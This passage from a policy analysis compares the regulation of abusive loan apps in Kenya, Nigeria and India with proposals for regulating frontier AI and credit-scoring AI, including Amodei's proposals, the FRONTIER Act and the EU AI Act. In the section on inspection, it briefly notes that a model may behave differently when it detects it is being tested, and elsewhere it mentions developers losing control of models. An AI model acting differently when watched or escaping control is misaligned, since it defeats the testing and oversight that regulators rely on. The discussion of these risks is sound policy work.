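| Borrowed a licence | 39 firms allegedly lent ₹22.2 billion in Kudos Finance's name | Licence cancelled; no known conviction |
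| Treated forced consent as permission | Many apps stopped working if users refused access to their data | Against Google's policy; doubtful under Kenyan privacy law |
| Swapped a banned data source for an open one | 23 approved Nigerian apps requested the call log, which Google's loan-app ban omits | Against Nigerian rules |
| Paid small fines | Whitepath's second penalty in Kenya was about $2,000 | Unlawful but cheap |
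| Sued | Airtime lenders' case led Nigeria to suspend its rules for cash loans too | Lawful; dismissed and under appeal |

The examples involve different companies, so they don't show that any one lender used all six. They also come from regulators, journalists and researchers who were looking for violations, and many lenders may have used none of the six.

Heavier penalties would have dealt with only some of this conduct. They would not have affected Opera's right to lend in Kenya, because it needed no licence there. Suing a regulator isn't evasion, because courts exist partly to check whether a regulator has exceeded its powers.

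The switch from address books to call logs shows that a ban on one named source of data gives companies a reason to find another. A broader ban on finding out whom the borrower knows would cover address books, call logs and any source that developers try next. But an inspector can check an app's permissions in seconds and needs much longer to establish a lender's purpose, so a regulator probably needs both kinds of rule. The same problem could arise with AI, because a law that covered only "machine learning" would give a lender a reason to call its model a scorecard.

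### Proposals for the most capable models

The closest counterpart to licensing loan apps is a set of proposals for the few companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a US law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside each company, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and some control over the pace of progress across the industry. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies the law would bind.

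Under the rules described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. The government could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret.

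A bill already before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, has some of the same elements. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that two Republican representatives proposed it in July 2026, with a Democrat among the cosponsors. The bill would require independent audits and incident reports, and a developer's duties would depend on its size.

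Amodei and Mutiso both ask for rules that would bind their own side of the market, and both could gain if the rules hurt less careful rivals. Mutiso acknowledges this, writing that for lenders who have invested in licences "the standard is their moat". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

Self-interest doesn't make either proposal wrong, and Amodei's would slow his own company's development of new models. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

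### Inspecting the system itself

Google and national regulators approved loan apps whose manifests listed banned permissions, so Akanji and colleagues want regulators to scan the apps instead of relying on documents alone. This would take little work, since language models took under two minutes per regulation to turn the legal text into a list of banned permissions for experts to check.

For frontier models, the counterpart is testing by outsiders. Amodei wants government agencies or licensed third parties to test them for risks in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, argued to Stanton for AI expertise that AI companies don't own. Regulators of loan apps would have needed the same independence from the lenders and from Google.

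An Android app's manifest lists the permissions it can request, which shows the most data it can take through them. The comparison fails because nobody can write such a list for a frontier model. Testers find the abilities they think to look for, and users may later find others. A model may also behave differently if a test contains clues that it is a test.

Even for loan apps, scanning the software reveals only part of the problem. The harassment happened in call centres, and the public learned about it from victims and from insiders such as the former agent who filmed for the BBC. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators with "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices, who could provide a similar inside view without relying on someone to risk their job. They might still hesitate to criticise a company that can dismiss them, so a law should specify who pays them and who can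 remove them.

### Responsibility for contractors and suppliers

India makes a licensed lender fully liable for the firms that run its apps and collect its debts, even if it did not know what they were doing. Monyango argues for the same principle in AI in *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability*, so that institutions, not algorithms, answer for decisions about lending, hiring and insurance. Mutiso wants each lender to name a person who is responsible for every model in use and reports to the board. He also wants suppliers to describe their training data and provide a log that an outside auditor can read.

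This approach works well when the deployer can control its contractor. A lender can listen to a call centre's recordings, change its targets or end the contract. But a lender that rents a large language model from a frontier developer can restrict what the model does for customers, and usually can't retrain it or inspect how the developer built it. If the lender alone were liable for a fault in the model, the developer would have little reason to fix it.

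The lender and the developer could each reasonably be held responsible for what they control. The lender should answer for how often its AI caller rings people and what it lets the caller do with their data, and the developer should answer for faults that appear no matter who uses the model. The EU's AI Act already gives separate duties to providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it.

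Liability also deters a company only up to the value of what it can lose. Kudos had ₹100 million of its own funds and allegedly let its name be used for loans worth 222 times as much. A cyberattack or an engineered disease could cause losses that even a very large AI company could not pay for. This is a reason to require safety measures in advance, as Amodei proposes, rather than rely only on compensation afterwards.

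### App stores, payment firms and computing power

App stores and payment companies let regulators act against lenders they couldn't find. Google removed 93 apps after the audit, and Nigeria's FCCPC ordered payment companies to stop serving lenders under investigation. Payment companies probably give regulators more control, because a lender can operate without the Play Store but still needs a way to move money.

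Advanced AI has choke points too, mainly the suppliers of specialised chips and the data centres that rent out computing power. Amodei wants the United States to block shipments of chips and semiconductor equipment to China, and to stop Chinese companies from using data centres remotely. His aim is partly to keep democracies ahead, so these controls are not purely a safety measure.

Regulators can use computing power as a choke point for training, because building a frontier model takes enormous amounts of it. Running a finished model takes far less. Once people download a model, they can copy it and run it on their own machines, and neither the developer nor a data centre can withdraw it. An abusive loan app is easier to stop, even after people have copied it, because it needs the payment system for every loan. Regulators have to deal with a dangerous downloadable model before its release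 or pursue each person who misuses it.

Whoever controls a choke point can also impose their mistakes on everyone who depends on it. Google's ban on loans due in full within 60 days would exclude the 28-day loans that seem to have improved borrowers' well-being in the Nigerian trial, and a Nigerian regulator that disagrees with Google can't overrule it. None of the three countries controls the supply of advanced chips either, so if that supply were used to govern AI, their governments would depend on decisions American officials make based on American priorities.

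### People who are not customers

Kenya's 2022 ban on debt shaming also protected people who had never borrowed, whereas India's complaints procedure for digital lending mentions only borrowers. Akanji and colleagues call the people in a borrower's address book "secondary victims".

Advanced AI could harm many more people who never used it, such as patients at a hospital that criminals attack using AI. Incident reporting is one way to protect them. Amodei wants developers to disclose serious incidents, with sensitive details sent to regulators or independent evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports.

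But these proposals rely on developers to report incidents. Regulators would have learned very little about loan apps if they had relied only on lenders' reports. In Kerala, police made their first arrests after a complaint from a teacher who had never borrowed from the app. An AI incident reporting system should likewise accept reports from anyone and give employees a safe way to make them.

Open reporting is necessary but would work less well for AI than for loan apps. A woman who gets a call about her cousin's loan knows at once that something is wrong, and the caller usually names the debt. A patient affected by an attack on a hospital may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Investigators would need developers' records to find out, and developers have no such records for a downloadable model running on someone else's computer.

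### Powers before harm is widespread

Tala launched its loan app in Kenya in March 2014, but Parliament didn't give the central bank power over such lenders until December 2021, more than seven years later. By then, millions of Kenyans had borrowed through apps. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says he thinks governments are far too slow for AI as well. Kenya's delay was nearly twice the four years in which, he notes, AI models went from hardly being able to program to writing most of the leading AI firms' software.

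Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that government should move faster and that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days is useful only if someone can act on what they learn during it. Kenya's data protection office had a law to enforce from the start but only one employee, and a frontier AI regulator that began the same way would still be hiring when the waiting period ended.

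The drawback of early rules is that officials write them with little evidence. Before India made its rules, a working group had counted the apps, surveyed lenders and studied thousands of complaints, and it could draw on long experience of debt collection. Regulators of advanced AI have no such history for the worst outcomes, and they could easily burden harmless products while missing dangerous ones. A broad rule can also create opponents who then threaten all of it, as happened when Nigeria regulated airtime credit together with cash loans.

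Waiting to regulate is probably more harmful with advanced AI, though. Loan apps harmed people one at a time over several years, so a late rule could still protect later borrowers. A large cyberattack or an engineered disease could do much of its damage before anyone complained. This justifies giving regulators early power to demand information and stop a release, even if they set detailed standards later, when they know more.

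### Harm that nobody intended

Abusive collectors meant to frighten people, and their victims knew it. That made the problem fairly easy to recognise and, in principle, easy to deter, since a lender can stop making threats if they cost more than they bring in. Amodei, by contrast, mainly fears that developers will lose control of their models, or that outsiders will misuse them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

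Fines do less against such accidents, because a developer can't decide not to have an undiscovered fault. But most developers don't want these outcomes, so they have more reason to cooperate with a tester than an abusive lender has to cooperate with the police. The danger is that a company in a hurry won't look hard enough for faults.

Amodei believes competition can also promote safety. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company with responsible practices attracts good staff and customers, and its rivals copy those practices to keep up. He says this has happened when job candidates told other companies why they chose Anthropic.

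The loan-app market offers little support for this idea. The lender in the Nigerian trial treated defaulters mildly, but harassment continued elsewhere. If borrowers with several debts pay the most frightening lender first, a lender loses money by being mild. The comparison may be unfair to Amodei, because leading AI researchers can choose between employers, while someone who needs money for medicine has little choice of lender. But he doesn't think voluntary action is enough either, and warns that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

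### Rights over automated credit decisions

Section 35 of Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 already gives people a right not to face a decision that significantly affects them if it rests solely on automated processing. Section 37 of Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 contains much the same right. Refusing a loan would often count as such a decision.

Both laws make an exception if the decision is necessary for a contract or if the person has consented. A lender can nearly always claim one or the other, particularly since many borrowers tap "I agree" without reading the terms. In practice, the laws mostly give people a right to have a person review the decision. A Kenyan lender must tell applicants in writing that software alone made the decision, and they can then ask for a new decision that involves a person. Nigerians can ask for human intervention and contest the outcome.

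Human review need not cost much if few people ask for it. On the invented figures above, a review takes 20 minutes of an officer's time and costs 83 shillings. If one applicant in 50 asked for one, reviews would add less than two shillings per application. Enforcement is the harder problem. None of the Kenyan penalties described earlier concerned an automated refusal, since all were for misused contacts, unwanted messages or a false guarantor.

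The word "solely" leaves another gap, because a lender could have an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in European law by holding that a credit bureau's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Kenyan and Nigerian courts don't have to follow that ruling, but the two countries' laws use similar wording.

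India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no equivalent right. It does require companies to make sure that personal data is accurate if they are likely to use it to make a decision about someone, which could help a person with a reissued phone number. But most of the act's duties start only in May 2027, under the timetable the government published in November 2025.

### Credit scoring under the EU's AI Act

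The EU's AI Act counts credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* explains that this covers systems that judge a person's creditworthiness or set a credit score, except those that detect financial fraud. The Nairobi start-up Moonshot checked for fraud by flagging phones that several people shared, and a similar check in Europe might be exempt from the high-risk rules.

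Providers of high-risk systems will have to document them, check their data for bias, keep logs and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It moved the start date for credit scoring to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

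One reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest.

Mutiso's article from September 2026 is therefore misleading about European law. He wrote that the EU's answer had arrived on 2 August and that it had published "the entire rulebook", but lenders have another 16 months and most of the standards are missing. The top penalty for mistakes in credit scoring, which fall under the high-risk rules, is 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, still far more than Kenya's privacy law allows. Mutiso put it at 7 per cent, which is the maximum for practices the act bans outright.

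The act also requires less outside inspection than Mutiso suggests. He described lenders submitting a system for assessment before using it on customers, but providers of credit-scoring systems can do that assessment themselves, much as lenders certify their own entries in India's app directory. This leaves much of the checking to market authorities after the system is in use.

*EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that, despite the delay to the Act's rules on high-risk systems, banks still had to tell customers from August 2026 when they were dealing with a chatbot. A similar duty in India, Kenya or Nigeria would directly affect AI debt collectors, which may collect less when people know they are talking to a machine.

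### AI bills and guidelines in the three countries

Kenya came closest to passing a general AI law. Ngugi reported in October that a Senate committee had rejected the Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, because it feared harsh penalties and compliance rules would stifle local innovation (*Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, 2026). Whitehead reported on 4 December that the committee wanted the Senate to wait for a national policy before legislating (*Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, 2026).

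Nigeria has no AI law in force either, as Godwin Agaba Ochube pointed out in June in allAfrica's *Ambition Without Architecture* (2026). He noted that the country's deposit insurer had named algorithmic bias as a risk to financial stability. Section 37 of the data protection act expressly covers profiling, but Ochube argued that profiling and automated bias largely fall outside the act. He may be right about how officials enforce it. In July, THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026) reported that a wider digital law was weeks away. It is unclear whether that law has since passed.

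The Indian government's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary measures instead of a new law. Three months earlier, a committee set up by the Reserve Bank of India had recommended that banks and other financial firms adopt board-approved AI policies. In all three countries, then, a borrower's main legal protection from a bad scoring model still comes from lending, consumer and privacy law.

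### Whether strict rules would cut off credit and useful AI

The Kenyan senators' worry is reasonable. Small companies in poorer countries have less money for lawyers and auditors, and their customers often have fewer alternatives. Mutiso thinks Europe was wrong to put a three-variable scorecard in the same category as a self-learning system that nobody can explain. He would put heavy duties only on opaque systems that make decisions with little human involvement, because applying them to simple scorecards "slows financial inclusion without protecting anyone". *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) also argues that the European law demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments only bought time.

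Mutiso overstates the reach of the European rules. The act's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so an expert scorecard could fall outside it. His own test also has a weakness, because opacity makes a decision hard to explain, but a simple system can do just as much harm. For example, a lender can use a lookup table to refuse everyone whose phone number is linked to a default.

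The cost argument is strongest for duties that cost the same whatever the lender's size. Suppose an outside audit of a scoring model costs KES 5 million, another invented figure. A lender that makes a million loans pays 5 shillings per loan. One that makes 10,000 pays 500 shillings per loan, more than six times the 75-shilling fee on a KES 500 loan. Strict audit rules could therefore push out small lenders and leave borrowers with less choice. Regulators could reduce this burden by auditing a supplier's model once for all the lenders that use it.

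Other rules barely burden honest lenders. A lender that doesn't call borrowers' relatives loses nothing when a regulator bans such calls, and deleting a banned permission from an app takes a developer minutes. Some lenders would earn less without threats or phone data and might refuse more applicants, but nobody has measured how many. The objection is a good reason to keep paperwork light for small lenders, but it does little to justify tolerating debt shaming.

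The proposed US rules for frontier models cover only a few large developers, so they would do less direct harm to poorer countries. A Kenyan start-up would be little affected if a new model arrived 90 days later. Limits on downloadable models could hurt it more, because these models let a small company run AI cheaply on its own machines without sending customers' data abroad. Longer delays could also hold back medical and scientific uses, which Amodei himself gives as a reason not to stop AI development altogether.

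Kenya doesn't need an AI act to introduce the simpler protections. Under the 2022 lending regulations, a licensed lender needed the central bank's permission to launch a loan product or change an existing one. If the new rules keep that requirement, the bank could then ask the lender for the model's error rates, the name of the person responsible for it and a sample of the explanations that refused applicants will receive.
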